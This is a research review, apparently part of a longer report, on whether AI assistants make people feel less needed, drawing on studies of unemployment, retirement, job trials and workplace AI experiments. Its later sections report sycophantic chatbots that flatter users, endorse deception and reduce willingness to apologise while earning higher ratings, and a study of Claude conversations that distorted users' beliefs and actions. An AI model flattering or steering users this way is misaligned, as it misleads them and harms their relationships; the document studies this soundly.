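The engineers might notice the loss if it made them less satisfied with their lives. People who rely on satisfaction scores expect that it would, because losing something good should lower people's ratings of their lives. The calculation with comfort and mattering showed that satisfaction can rise while mattering falls, but its numbers were invented. The best evidence on whether this happens to real people comes from those who lost a role, or lived without one, before AI assistants existed.

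In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), Chan, Bales and colleagues at Google DeepMind review much of this evidence to learn how people might fare if AI took over most paid work. They cover studies of the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and others who don't work or don't need to. They chose the studies by their own judgment and left out trials of universal basic income, which pays people whether or not they work.

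A study has to measure both satisfaction and mattering in the same people to show that one holds up while the other falls. Hardly any of these studies measured mattering, so a fall in it usually has to be inferred from the loss of a role. That inference is unreliable because a man who loses his job may take on another role in which he matters, such as collecting his children from school or keeping his mother company.

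### What work provides besides income

In 1981 the social psychologist Marie Jahoda distinguished the manifest purpose of a job, earning a living, from five latent, or unintended, benefits: time structure, social contact, status and identity, regular activity, and collective purpose (shared goals that go beyond one's own). She thought unemployment makes people miserable mainly because they lose these latent benefits.

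Two of the five items on Jahoda's list are close to mattering. Collective purpose resembles social contribution, and status partly depends on whether others value a person. But no item covers being needed by a particular person, such as a colleague.

David Fryer replied in 1986 that unemployment harms people mainly through lost income. People under severe financial strain can't plan for the future or act on their plans, and Fryer thought this loss of agency caused their distress. The manager has kept the salary, so Fryer's account gives no reason to expect much harm. Under Jahoda's, we would expect some if the manager's status or sense of shared purpose has suffered.

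The evidence supports both accounts. Chan and colleagues describe an Australian study in which financial strain was the strongest predictor of unemployed people's wellbeing, but status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it. Social contact and regular activity did not. Another study found that plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets. Attitudes to work also differ between the two places, so money may not explain the whole gap. Still, the effect of money is large enough that a study of lost mattering has to hold income constant, or it will mostly measure the effects of lost income.

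### Losing a job

Unemployment lowers life satisfaction. Chan and colleagues cite studies that follow the same people over time and studies of mass layoffs, in which workers lose their jobs regardless of their state of mind. Satisfaction falls more than lost income can explain, and it falls further the longer people are out of work.

How people feel during the day may hardly change when they lose a job. Some research finds that employed and unemployed people report about the same average affect, because many people don't enjoy working and the unemployed have more time for leisure. Suppose someone spends eight hours a day at work, which they rate 5 out of 10 for enjoyment, and eight hours at leisure, which they rate 7, for an average of 6. If they lose the job and have sixteen hours of leisure, but worry lowers their rating of it to 6, their average is still 6.

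A developer could therefore miss the harm by asking people every evening how their day had felt, but would probably see it by asking about their lives as a whole. This counts in favour of life satisfaction as a measure. If losing a job makes people matter less, their life satisfaction falls too.

But life satisfaction may be falling for a different reason, which is that other people expect the unemployed to have a job. Chan and colleagues describe a German study of people who were unemployed when they reached retirement age. Their life satisfaction rose significantly once they counted as retired, although their income and daily routine had barely changed. Presumably nobody needed them more than before, but other people no longer expected them to work. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23 percent when people passed their country's early retirement age, again without a significant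 increase in government payments or social activities.

Much of the dissatisfaction of the unemployed thus seems to come from breaking a social norm. The manager is not breaking one, because he or she still has a respectable job title. The manager also still has a salary, so two of the main reasons unemployed people rate their lives so low do not apply. A drop in life satisfaction after a layoff is therefore weak evidence that the manager's would drop.

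### Retirement, choice and volunteering

Retirees are also no longer needed at work, yet in the American surveys that Chan and colleagues cite, over 90 percent of them are satisfied with their lives. Mo Wang's 2007 study followed people through retirement and found that about 70 percent kept roughly the same level of wellbeing. About 25 percent dipped and then recovered, and about 5 percent improved, many of them after leaving stressful or unhappy circumstances. No group had a lasting decline, but the samples included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, which may make the results look too positive.

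A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found that retirement is associated with slightly lower eudaimonic wellbeing on average, including a weaker sense of purpose. But purpose often increases after retirement among people with lower incomes and less education, or those who had physically demanding jobs with little autonomy.

Among large, ordinary populations, retirees come closest to showing steady satisfaction with falling mattering. But the satisfaction and purpose results come from different studies, and purpose is not the same as mattering. A retiree who feels less purpose may still matter a great deal to grandchildren who come over every day after school.

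People's wellbeing after they stop working depends heavily on whether they chose to stop. Between 20 and 30 percent of retirees feel they were forced out, for example by illness, a layoff or the need to care for someone. These retirees report worse physical and mental wellbeing than those who left by choice, even when researchers compare people with similar health, income and previous jobs. Chan and colleagues consider choice one of the main reasons retirees do so much better than the unemployed.

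A study of mothers suggests that choice can affect wellbeing more than being needed does. The mothers' wellbeing depended most on whether their employment matched their wishes. Those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst off, although mothers at home with small children are about as needed as anyone can be. Similarly, grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to have better mental health, but those who become a child's main carer tend to have more stress and lower wellbeing. Both groups probably matter a great deal to someone and still feel worse, so people can evidently be needed and have low satisfaction.

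Nobody forced the manager out, but the manager didn't choose the change either, because the colleagues decided to stop asking. If choice protects people's satisfaction, a manager who had longed for fewer interruptions should be more satisfied with the quiet than one who had enjoyed them.

Retirees can also find new people to help. According to Chan and colleagues, volunteering can improve older adults' life satisfaction, purpose and health. An hour a week is enough for some benefit, and more than two hours adds little. The benefits are larger when volunteers feel appreciated, which suggests that adding value helps people more when they also feel valued. If so little is enough, the manager might make up for the lost questions with one evening a week at a homework club. But volunteering adds a role, so this evidence doesn't show what happens when someone loses one. Healthy, sociable people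 are also more likely to volunteer in the first place.

In Swedish and American studies, between 85 and 89 percent of lottery winners kept working, even though they could afford to stop. The average prize in one American study was $7.2 million in today's money. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours. Winners were more likely to stay if work was central to their identity or their job was psychologically rewarding. The studies show that people want something from work besides money, but it could be routine or company as easily as being needed.

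### Paid work against cash in a refugee camp

An experiment in Bangladesh came closer to the question, because it gave people the same income whether or not they were given a job. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) recruited 745 Rohingya refugees aged 18 to 45, about a third of them women, for *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*. The law bars these refugees from formal employment, and none of the participants had worked in the previous two weeks.

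The researchers randomly assigned 149 blocks of the camps, with five participants in each, to one of three groups for eight weeks:

| Group | Blocks | Weekly pay | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 33 | 50 taka ($0.60) | Answered a five-minute survey each week |
| Cash | 33 | 450 taka ($5.30) | Answered the same survey |
| Work | 83 | 450 taka on average | Answered the survey and worked about three days a week |

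Participants had almost no savings, and the researchers estimate that 450 taka at least doubled what a person could consume in a week. On working days, participants walked around their block four times and marked on picture sheets whether their neighbours were napping, eating or sitting at a tea stall. This took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told participants that aid organizations would use the information to provide better services.

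Work improved people's overall wellbeing far more than cash did. An index of seven measures, including depression, stress and life satisfaction, rose by 0.21 in the work group compared with the control group. In the cash group it rose by 0.06, which could be due to chance. But life satisfaction itself rose significantly in both groups, and work had no clear advantage over cash.

One question came very close to measuring mattering. Participants thought of the person they most respected "who brings greatest value to your family," ranked that person 10 and then ranked themselves. This measures how much they felt they added value to particular people and, to some extent, how respected they felt. The work group's ranking rose by 0.11 standard deviations compared with the control group, while the cash group's fell by 0.06. The 0.17 gap between the work and cash groups is unlikely to be due to chance,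 but the cash group's fall on its own could be.

Measuring only life satisfaction would have shown that the cash helped and given little reason to offer work. The question about family value showed a difference that the satisfaction scale did not. This is good evidence that satisfaction can be a poor guide to the feeling of mattering, but much weaker evidence that satisfaction rises while that feeling falls.

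The cash group's fall came from the men, who ranked themselves lower with cash but higher with work. Women ranked themselves higher with either. Hussam and colleagues suggest that a handout may be especially hard on men in a community that expects them to be breadwinners. Depression also rose slightly among men who received only cash, while it fell a little among women in both groups and a lot among men who worked. Because the gain in life satisfaction is an average over men and women, it may not have come from the men who felt less valuable.

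The result is odd for anyone who thinks mattering is a fact. The men in the cash group brought home as much money as the workers and far more than the control group. If the money helped their families, they were adding more value than before, yet they apparently felt that they added less. Perhaps they thought only earned money counted, much as Americans tend to see help given to strangers as more of a contribution than help given to family.

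The researchers also looked for other reasons why work might have helped, several of which match Jahoda's latent benefits. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than the cash group, and the two groups reported spending their time in much the same way. The researchers gave some randomly chosen workers a calendar of their working days, but it made no difference to their wellbeing. Participants' ranking of their value to the community rose less than their ranking within the family, and the difference between groups in the community ranking mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for the family ranking. Value to the family is therefore the best-supported explanation. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to feel valuable, so something else about the job may have improved their wellbeing.

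Doing the work seems to have helped more than having the job. Since working days varied from week to week, the researchers could compare the same person shortly after a day's work and several days later. Each additional day since the last day of work lowered reported wellbeing by about 0.1 standard deviations. The manager might therefore feel worse despite still having the job, because they do less of what colleagues valued.

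At the end, the researchers offered the workers one more week and asked how little pay they would accept. Of those who wanted the week, 73 percent would work for nothing. Most of these still preferred working unpaid to answering a short survey for 200 taka, about as much as the average participant had in savings. From the working paper's detailed figures, this group works out to 55 percent of all the workers. The share willing to give up cash to keep working unpaid is 66 percent in the version that Hussam and colleagues published in the *American Economic Review*, so by either figure most people wanted the job for more than its pay.

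The participants were displaced people with little to do each day, and 78 percent of them met the study's threshold for depression. A busy engineering manager may benefit less from a small extra task. More importantly, the participants had no jobs when the trial began, so it tested the effect of gaining a role. Losing a role may not simply have the reverse effect.

### A job guarantee in Marienthal

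Jahoda's ideas about work began in Marienthal, an Austrian factory village where most residents lost their jobs during the Great Depression. She studied the village with Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, and they published a classic account of it in 1933. One woman told them she longed to return to the factory, and "not only for the money."

Ninety years later, the Austrian employment service offered a job to everyone in the surrounding municipality who had been out of work for at least nine months. The programme ran from October 2020 to March 2024, and Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*. Participants could decline the job without losing their benefits. Some went to private employers with a subsidy, but most joined a new social enterprise, where they made furniture, tended gardens or helped elderly residents. A former canteen worker who did an internship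 at a funeral parlour turned out to be good at painting, and now decorates urns there.

Kasy and Lehner paired the first 62 participants by age, education and work history, then randomly chose one person from each pair to start four months before the other. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when the early group had started work and the late group was still in training. About 21 people in each group answered. The table gives their average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

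| Measure | Early group | Late group | Difference | Chance of a gain this large if the job had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood and energy in the past two weeks | 73.2 | 58.4 | 14.8 | 3% |
| Being important to friends, who value one's company | 75.3 | 61.5 | 13.8 | 3% |
| Being a valuable part of society and contributing to it | 61.6 | 55.3 | 6.3 | 16% |

The second row measures feeling valued, and the third measures something close to social contribution. Not everyone in the early group had a job yet, so Kasy and Lehner estimate that employment itself had about twice these effects. The gain in feeling valued was clearer, but with so few people the difference between the two rows could easily be chance.

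Mood and the feeling of mattering therefore rose together, as people who rely on satisfaction scores would predict. However, the mood scale measures affect, and the survey had no standard life-satisfaction scale. The early group's average income was also about 390 euros a month higher. Kasy and Lehner doubt that this explains such large effects, because other studies have found that cash payments do little for wellbeing in rich countries. But unlike the Bangladesh study, theirs had no group that received the money without a job, so they can't rule it out.

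The gains seem to have lasted. In February 2022 participants scored 65 out of 100 on a scale of Jahoda's latent benefits and financial strain, compared with 52 among long-term unemployed people in similar towns. Only 30 percent of the comparison group responded, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between the early and late groups.

While still in training, members of the late group already rated their social status higher than unemployed people in the other towns did, but they scored about the same on the scale of latent benefits. This is a small hint that the prospect of a job may be enough to make people feel better placed in society before they have done anything for anyone.

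### How often the pattern has appeared

These studies can be compared by what they found on satisfaction and on mattering.

| Case | Satisfaction or mood | Mattering, or the nearest thing to it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a job | Life satisfaction fell; daily affect often held steady | Probably fell, but inferred |
| Becoming a retiree after unemployment | Life satisfaction rose | Probably unchanged, but inferred |
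| Retiring by choice | Mostly steady | Purpose slightly lower on average; mattering inferred |
| Becoming a grandchild's main carer | Wellbeing tended to fall | Probably rose, but inferred |
| Receiving cash in the refugee camp | Life satisfaction rose | Felt value to family fell slightly, perhaps by chance |
| Receiving work in the refugee camp | Life satisfaction rose | Felt value to family rose |
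| Receiving a guaranteed job in Marienthal | Mood rose | Feeling valued rose; sense of contributing uncertain |

The cash group is the only case in which satisfaction rose while a measure of mattering fell, and that fall was too small to be sure of. It was 0.06 standard deviations in a group of 165 people, and a trial would need thousands in each group to detect a fall that size reliably. Retirement by choice is a weaker but far more common example. Satisfaction holds steady for most people who choose to retire, while sense of purpose falls slightly on average.

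Nobody has clearly demonstrated the pattern, but few researchers could have seen it. Only the two experiments asked people anything close to whether they mattered to others, and both were designed to give people work. A much better test would be a study of people who keep their income and job title but are no longer asked for help, which none of these cases provides.

Life satisfaction falls sharply when people lose income, break a norm or have no choice, so the cases suggest it is most likely to hold up when a loss of mattering involves none of these. A manager whom nobody consults, for example, has lost no income and broken no norm. The loss may be even harder to detect if it happens to everyone. Chan and colleagues describe a British study in which unemployment did less damage to people's wellbeing when their partner, others in their household or many people of the same sex in their region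 were also out of work. If people also judge how needed they are by comparing themselves with those around them, managers in an office where nobody asks anybody for help may be about as satisfied as ever.

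## Do assistants make people less needed?

Whether AI assistants lead colleagues to ask each other for help less depends on what users would otherwise have done with their questions. A manager loses a chance to be useful when an engineer asks an assistant instead of her, but loses nothing if the engineer would otherwise have searched a manual or given up.

In November 2026, Zach Mercurio, who studies leadership and purpose, wrote in *Harvard Business Review* about a manager at a building materials company. SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026) repeats the manager's words: "No one really asks me anything anymore. They just ask Copilot."

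### Why people stop asking

Suppose an engineer wants to know why an old pump design failed, and the manager remembers. To ask, the engineer has to find the manager, interrupt them, admit to not knowing, and guess how welcome the question will be. The assistant is already open on the screen, so the engineer asks it instead, gets a usable answer and carries on working, and the manager never learns that there was a question.

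Convenience explains much of why workers turn to AI instead of a colleague. Microsoft asked 31,000 workers in 31 countries for their reasons, and according to SmarterArticles the most common, given by 42 percent, was that AI is available around the clock. Another 30 percent mentioned speed and quality. Embarrassment probably matters too. *Workers Are Asking AI Agents Questions Over Their Managers* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which workers were 17 times more likely to ask an AI agent an obvious question than to ask their manager. But many of those workers might never have asked their manager, so the number of questions people ask assistants may overstate what their colleagues have lost.

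People also tend to underestimate how welcome their questions are. Zhao and Epley (2022), in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, ran six experiments with 2,118 people in the United States. In the first, 201 visitors to a park imagined either asking to use a stranger's phone or being the stranger. Those who imagined asking rated the stranger's willingness to help at 5.2 out of 10, while those who imagined being asked rated their own at 6.7.

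Such a gap could just mean that people like to think of themselves as kind. The later experiments are more convincing because some used real requests, such as asking someone to take a photo. Across the experiments, helpers felt better about helping than askers expected, by 0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations. Askers were mostly further off about how inconvenienced helpers would feel, by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

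These mistakes could keep people from asking for help. In a pilot test with 75 people, those who expected a helper to feel more inconvenienced and annoyed were less willing to ask. Epley told Chicago Booth that in some ways it is "actually unkind not to ask for help" when the other person would be happy to give it.

Earlier research by Vanessa Bohns and others suggested that people say yes more often than askers expect because refusing is awkward. If that were the only reason, helpers might be relieved not to be asked. But Zhao and Epley found that helpers said they were motivated more by wanting to help, and less by social pressure, than askers thought. Askers also didn't reliably underestimate how uncomfortable it would be for helpers to refuse.

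Zhao and Epley's experiments involved single favours, most of them small. Someone who gladly takes one photo for a stranger may be less happy to explain the same spreadsheet for the fourth time in a week. The experiments measured mood and inconvenience, so they show that helping is often pleasant but not that helpers feel needed.

When people ask each other fewer questions, they may lose track of who can answer them. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term "transactive memory" for a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. Colleagues keep it up to date partly by asking one another questions. An engineer who joins the firm after everyone has switched to the assistant may never find out that the manager knows about pumps.

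The manager's knowledge may also fade. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed the first year of an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans, working with 42 staff, including doctors, physicists and administrators. Planning became 15 percent faster, but one specialist said, "My intuition is rusting," and others feared becoming bystanders in their own practice. The study had no comparison group and relied largely on what staff said, so it can't show how much skill, if any, they lost. If they did lose skill, their colleagues would have a good reason not to consult them, even if the system were switched off.

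### A two-person calculation

Suppose Ana and Ben work together, and an answer is worth 10 points to whoever needs it. If one asks the other, the asker loses 2 points in time and awkwardness, and the helper loses 1 point by helping but gains 5 from feeling needed. The assistant's answer is just as good, and the asker loses nothing by asking it.

| What Ana does | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
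| Asks Ben | 10 − 2 = 8 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 12 |
| Asks the assistant | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Ana gains 2 points by asking the assistant, and Ben loses 4. If the developer asks Ana to rate the conversation, the rating goes up.

Now suppose Ben also has a question for Ana. If they ask each other, each gets 8 points for the answer and 4 for helping, for a total of 12. If both ask the assistant, each gets 10, so both are worse off even though the answers are easier to get.

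They may switch anyway. If Ana uses the assistant while Ben still asks her, she gets 10 + 4 = 14 instead of 12, and he gets only 8. If Ben has already switched, Ana gets 10 by switching too and 8 by still asking him. Each gains 2 points by switching, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The engineers face the same one when they each choose a faster answer and end up in a firm where nobody needs anyone.

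With different numbers, the assistant is better for everybody. Say helping takes 4 points from the helper and gives back only 1, as it might for the daughter whose father calls eleven times a day about his keys. When one person asks another for help, the asker then gets 8 and the helper gets 1 − 4 = −3, for a total of 5. If two people in this situation ask each other, each ends up with 5, and if both switch to the assistant, each gets 10.

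In general, asking a person produces the higher total only if

b > c + h + q

where b is what the helper gains from feeling needed, c is the cost of asking, h is the cost of helping, and q is how much better the assistant's answer is. In the first example 5 is greater than 2 + 1 + 0. If the assistant's answer were worth 13 instead of 10, the right-hand side would be 6 and the assistant would come out ahead. As assistants improve, q grows, and fewer questions pass the test.

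A considerate asker might avoid the dilemma, but only if she judges the helper's feelings correctly. Suppose Ana gives each of Ben's points 0.6 of the weight of her own. In the first example, asking him is worth 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 10.4 to her, which is more than the 10 she gets from the assistant. But if she wrongly believes that helping takes 4 points from Ben and gives him only 1, asking him seems to be worth 8 + 0.6 × (−3) = 6.2, so she uses the assistant. Her mistake is an exaggerated version of the one that Zhao and Epley found, and it deprives Ben of something he would have enjoyed.

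The calculation also treats every question alike, but the fiftieth of the week probably benefits a helper less than the first, and which questions people stop asking can matter more than how many. Suppose a manager gets 50 questions a week and loses 1 point answering each. The ten most interesting give the manager 5 points each in feeling needed, and the other forty give 1 each, so the manager's net gain is 10 × 4 + 40 × 0 = 40 points. If the assistant takes all 50 questions, the colleagues gain 2 points on each, or 100, and the manager loses 40, for a net gain of 60. If it takes only the forty less interesting ones, the colleagues gain 80 and the manager loses nothing, for a net gain of 80.

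### What workers report

The most direct figures come from a survey by BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, and the Stanford Social Media Lab. It covered just over 1,000 full-time desk workers in more than 20 industries in the United States. SmarterArticles reports that 49 percent said teammates come to them less often because those teammates go to AI first. Eighty-three percent said AI replaces a teammate for quick information, and 37 percent said it does so for routine conversations or check-ins.

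One person who stops asking questions can affect several colleagues, which may explain how 49 percent could be getting fewer questions when only 20 percent said they habitually go to AI rather than to colleagues. In a team of five, if each person has a 20 percent chance of being a habitual AI user, the chance that at least one of a member's four teammates is one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent.

A bigger difficulty is that people can't see the questions their colleagues no longer bring to them. Someone whose colleagues ask less may blame AI when the colleagues have in fact become more experienced, moved to another floor or started working from home. The BetterUp question combined the change and its cause, so respondents had to guess at the cause. BetterUp gathered its data before Mercurio's article appeared, so the article can't explain the 49 percent, but the idea that AI replaces colleagues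 was already familiar.

A much larger survey suggests something similar from the asker's side. KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries in 2025, and teaiops' *Why AI-Empowered Teams Cooperate Less* reports that half of employees said they use AI instead of collaborating with colleagues. This is better evidence that AI replaces some contact, because people know more about whom they ask than about why others don't ask them. It doesn't show how much contact AI replaces, because someone who used AI this way once could give the same answer as someone who does so all day.

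*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and on interviews with 53 of them. Many questions they used to ask colleagues now went to Claude first, and they saved the harder ones, or those that needed more context, for one another. One senior employee found it sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but recognized that they got better answers and learned faster.

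That employee felt a loss even though the junior staff were better off, as Ben does when Ana stops asking. But about half of those interviewed said collaboration in their teams hadn't changed. The habit of keeping hard questions for people also resembles the better outcome for the manager with 50 questions a week. Anthropic's staff are unusual, though, because they build the product they were describing, and now that stronger models are available, they may have fewer hard questions to ask one another.

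Some workers report the opposite effect. An article on blogread.cn cites a study in *Harvard Business Review* in which people who used AI to offload repetitive work reported less burnout and more connection with their peers, because they had more time away from the keyboard. People with supportive colleagues and sensible managers may be more likely to use AI this way, so the connection could have come first. Still, the study suggests that an assistant can give people more time for one another, even if it also gives them less reason to ask each other for help.

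None of these surveys measured whether people felt they mattered. Someone who gets fewer questions has probably lost some chances to add value, but may feel relieved, especially if the questions were dull.

### Fewer questions in public

Question-and-answer websites keep a public record of requests for help, so researchers can count these requests without relying on anyone's memory. On Stack Overflow, programmers post problems and volunteers answer them for thanks and points.

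Activity on Stack Overflow fell quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared the site with Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then of little use. Within six months, posting had fallen by about 25 percent relative to these sites.

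The comparison makes it likely that ChatGPT caused much of the fall, since a general decline in online forums should have affected the other sites too. But it isn't a randomized experiment, so something else could have happened to Stack Overflow in the same months. Votes on posts changed little, which suggests that ChatGPT replaced more than the poor questions volunteers would have been glad to lose.

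Each question that goes unposted is one fewer chance for a volunteer to help. But volunteers who still found as many questions as they could answer may not have noticed the decline. The researchers counted posts and votes, which don't show whether volunteers felt less needed.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that activity declined on Stack Overflow but saw no sign of a decline in Reddit's forums for programmers. They suggest that social ties protected the Reddit communities. People may go to Stack Overflow for answers and to Reddit partly for company, just as some colleagues would still stop by the manager's desk if they no longer needed advice.

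### Experiments with AI at work

Surveys and website records can't easily separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes at the same time, but randomized experiments can.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for new products. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one colleague, and with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. The table compares each group with people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations. The figures for positive emotions show how much more enthusiasm, energy and excitement rose during the task.

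| Group | Quality of the solution | Positive emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 | +0.27 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | +0.46 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | +0.64 |

Adding a colleague improved the quality of the solution by 0.24 without AI, but by only 0.02 (0.39 − 0.37) with AI. The colleague made almost no difference to the result when AI was available, though both people in the pair may have worked just as hard. In *Replaceable but Employed*, Gans (2026) argues that automation can reduce the value of work in this way before it eliminates any jobs.

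People with experience had particular reason to worry, because less experienced employees who once needed their help could now manage without it. Employees who rarely developed products did poorly alone, but with AI they did about as well as teams that included someone who developed products as a core part of the job.

Working with a colleague still seems to have helped people produce the best ideas. Of the people who worked alone without AI, 5.8 percent produced a solution in the top tenth. The figure was 1.9 percentage points higher for individuals with AI and 9.2 points higher for pairs with AI, although the difference between those two groups could be due to chance. Pairs without AI were the best at picking the strongest of their own five ideas, choosing it about half the time, compared with about 37 percent for people with AI.

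The emotional results look good if satisfaction is the measure. People alone with AI felt at least as much of a lift as people with a human partner, and reported less anxiety, frustration and distress than people alone without AI. A human partner still seems to have added something when AI was present, since pairs with AI scored 0.18 higher than individuals with AI (0.64 versus 0.46).

But enthusiasm, energy and excitement are emotions, and nobody asked participants whether their partner needed them. A participant who felt both excited and superfluous could have reported only the excitement. The experiment is therefore causal evidence that AI can reduce what a colleague adds to the work while people's mood improves, but it does not show how much the colleague felt they mattered.

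The participants also had little time to miss working with someone, since most of the pairs were near strangers who worked together online for one day. The researchers caution that they measured immediate reactions. People whose mood improved more also expected to use AI more in future, so a good first experience might lead them to work without a colleague more often.

### When the AI joins the group

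A smaller experiment at the University of California, Irvine, came closer to measuring mattering. *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes how 80 undergraduates discussed by text chat whether to send rescuers to a climber stranded in a storm. In 16 of the 33 groups, two students worked with an AI teammate called Clever Lamarr. The other 17 groups had three students.

Clever Lamarr talked more than anyone else in all 16 of its groups but contributed less new information than the students did. Students in those groups took up each other's ideas less than those in all-student groups, averaging 0.065 rather than 0.098 on a measure of how far people's messages responded to others'. They also said that influence over the discussion was less equal.

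The researchers measured belonging by asking students how valued, accepted and connected they felt. Students with an AI teammate averaged 4.58, compared with 5.27 for the others, a difference that was only borderline significant after correction for the number of tests. The score combines all three feelings, so it is unclear how much of the difference was in mattering.

Within the AI groups, students felt less valued when the AI took up more of the conversation. The correlation was −0.52, but with only 16 groups, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to nearly zero. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, points out that the researchers didn't control how much the AI talked. Students who felt ignored may have gone quiet, which would have increased the AI's share of the conversation.

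Graffius also notes that the AI groups had one fewer human. A student grouped with Clever Lamarr had one other person who might respond, instead of two. The researchers would have needed groups of two students without AI to separate the effect of adding an AI from that of removing a person. The experiment is closer to a firm replacing a team member with an AI than to a firm giving an existing team an assistant.

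The session lasted about 18 minutes, and an AI that talks too much isn't much like one that waits for questions. A later five-week study from the same laboratory, *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the AI's role makes a difference. It randomly assigned 17 student teams one of two AI teammates. One challenged the group when it agreed too quickly. The other invited quiet members to speak and pointed out overlooked contributions, but was not allowed to propose solutions.

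After each session, students rated how well their team combined ideas, built on one another's ideas and dealt with disagreement. Teams with the supportive AI began with lower ratings than the others and ended with higher ones. The supportive AI withheld its own solutions, so this result is consistent with students having more chances to add value. But students rated the supportive AI less helpful than the challenging AI in every session.

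This study had no teams without AI, so it can't show that the supportive AI made students more useful to each other than they would have been without it. Answers to its three questions about teamwork also weren't very consistent with one another. But given the change over five weeks, the 18-minute experiment might have ended differently if the groups had kept meeting, particularly with an AI that tried to include people.

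### Friends and family

Most of this evidence concerns work, but people also take questions to assistants that they might have taken to a friend. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied whether a sycophantic chatbot, one that agrees with users and praises them too readily, changes how they feel about other people. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) explains that the researchers gave each participant a more or less sycophantic chatbot for three weeks, and mainly compared the sycophantic version with a neutral one.

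People who used the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one, but they didn't spend measurably less time with others (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations). Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the chatbot changed how people saw their relationships more than it changed their behavior. How the chatbot compared with the people in participants' lives seemed to matter more than how good it felt on its own.

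One possible explanation is that users complained about their friends to a chatbot that took their side. The researchers tested this with another 1,099 people and found that discussing a conflict once with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more than discussing it with a neutral one did. Repeated conversations might still have that effect.

These results don't show that friends became less needed, because time together is a poor measure of that. Two friends can still spend every Friday evening together after one has stopped asking the other for advice. But if human company starts to feel like more of an effort, so does asking a person for help. If that effort rose from 2 points to 3 in the two-person calculation, the assistant's advantage for the asker would grow from 2 points to 3, even if its answers were no better.

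The comparison was also between two chatbots, so the harm comes from flattery and not necessarily from chatbot use itself. A neutral assistant that answers a tax question might leave people's view of their friends unchanged and still take away a friend's chance to answer.

### What the trials have not measured

No randomized trial of an AI assistant appears to have measured mattering with any of the five established scales. Ruan and colleagues say that few studies examine how AI affects social relationships. The closest measure in the experiments is the belonging score used at Irvine, which covers feeling valued but not adding value.

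Other experiments measure how AI affects the person using it. In one with 269 participants, described in beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, Lee, Yin and colleagues found that relying on AI reduced people's confidence in their abilities, their sense of owning the work and their sense that it was meaningful. Working actively with the AI lessened these effects. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* reports that people who had copied and pasted AI responses were 21 percent less satisfied with the outcome when they went back to writing by hand.

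People who paste in an assistant's answer may well feel that they contributed little. They can change that by writing more of the answer themselves, and an employer can find out how they feel by asking. The manager's problem, however, comes from how other people use the assistant, and nobody in these experiments was in the manager's position.

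## Do the measures used for AI register mattering?

The manager's problem could still show up in the scores that developers and researchers already collect. A score registers mattering if it changes when users feel less valued, when they do less for others, or when their conversations with an assistant make someone else less needed. Whether a score changes in these cases depends on who answers, when they answer and what the questions cover.

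### Ratings of answers

Users who click thumbs-up and paid raters who choose between two replies judge only the text on the screen. This is why Ana's rating goes up in the two-person calculation when she stops asking Ben.

Ratings can reflect whether users feel valued, but they are a misleading measure of whether other people value them. A user may click thumbs-up because they enjoy hearing that they were right all along, even though no other person thinks better of them than before.

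Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of flattery in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisers did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

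People who got the sycophantic replies became more convinced they were in the right. Their willingness to repair the relationship, for instance by apologizing, was 28 percent lower in the imagined conflicts and 10 percent lower in the real ones. Yet they rated the replies about 9 percent higher in quality and were about 13 percent more willing to use the chatbot again.

An apology is something one person does for another, so this is good evidence that ratings can rise while users become less inclined to do things for others. A developer who trained on those ratings would favour the replies that made apologies less likely. But the researchers measured intentions rather than actual apologies, and they didn't ask the other person in each conflict how valued they felt. The manager's case also doesn't depend on flattery, since an honest assistant would still have taken the colleagues' questions.

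*Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic, found a similar pattern in real conversations. The researchers used AI to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases were rare, at about 1 conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. In one kind of distorted action, users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written in full.

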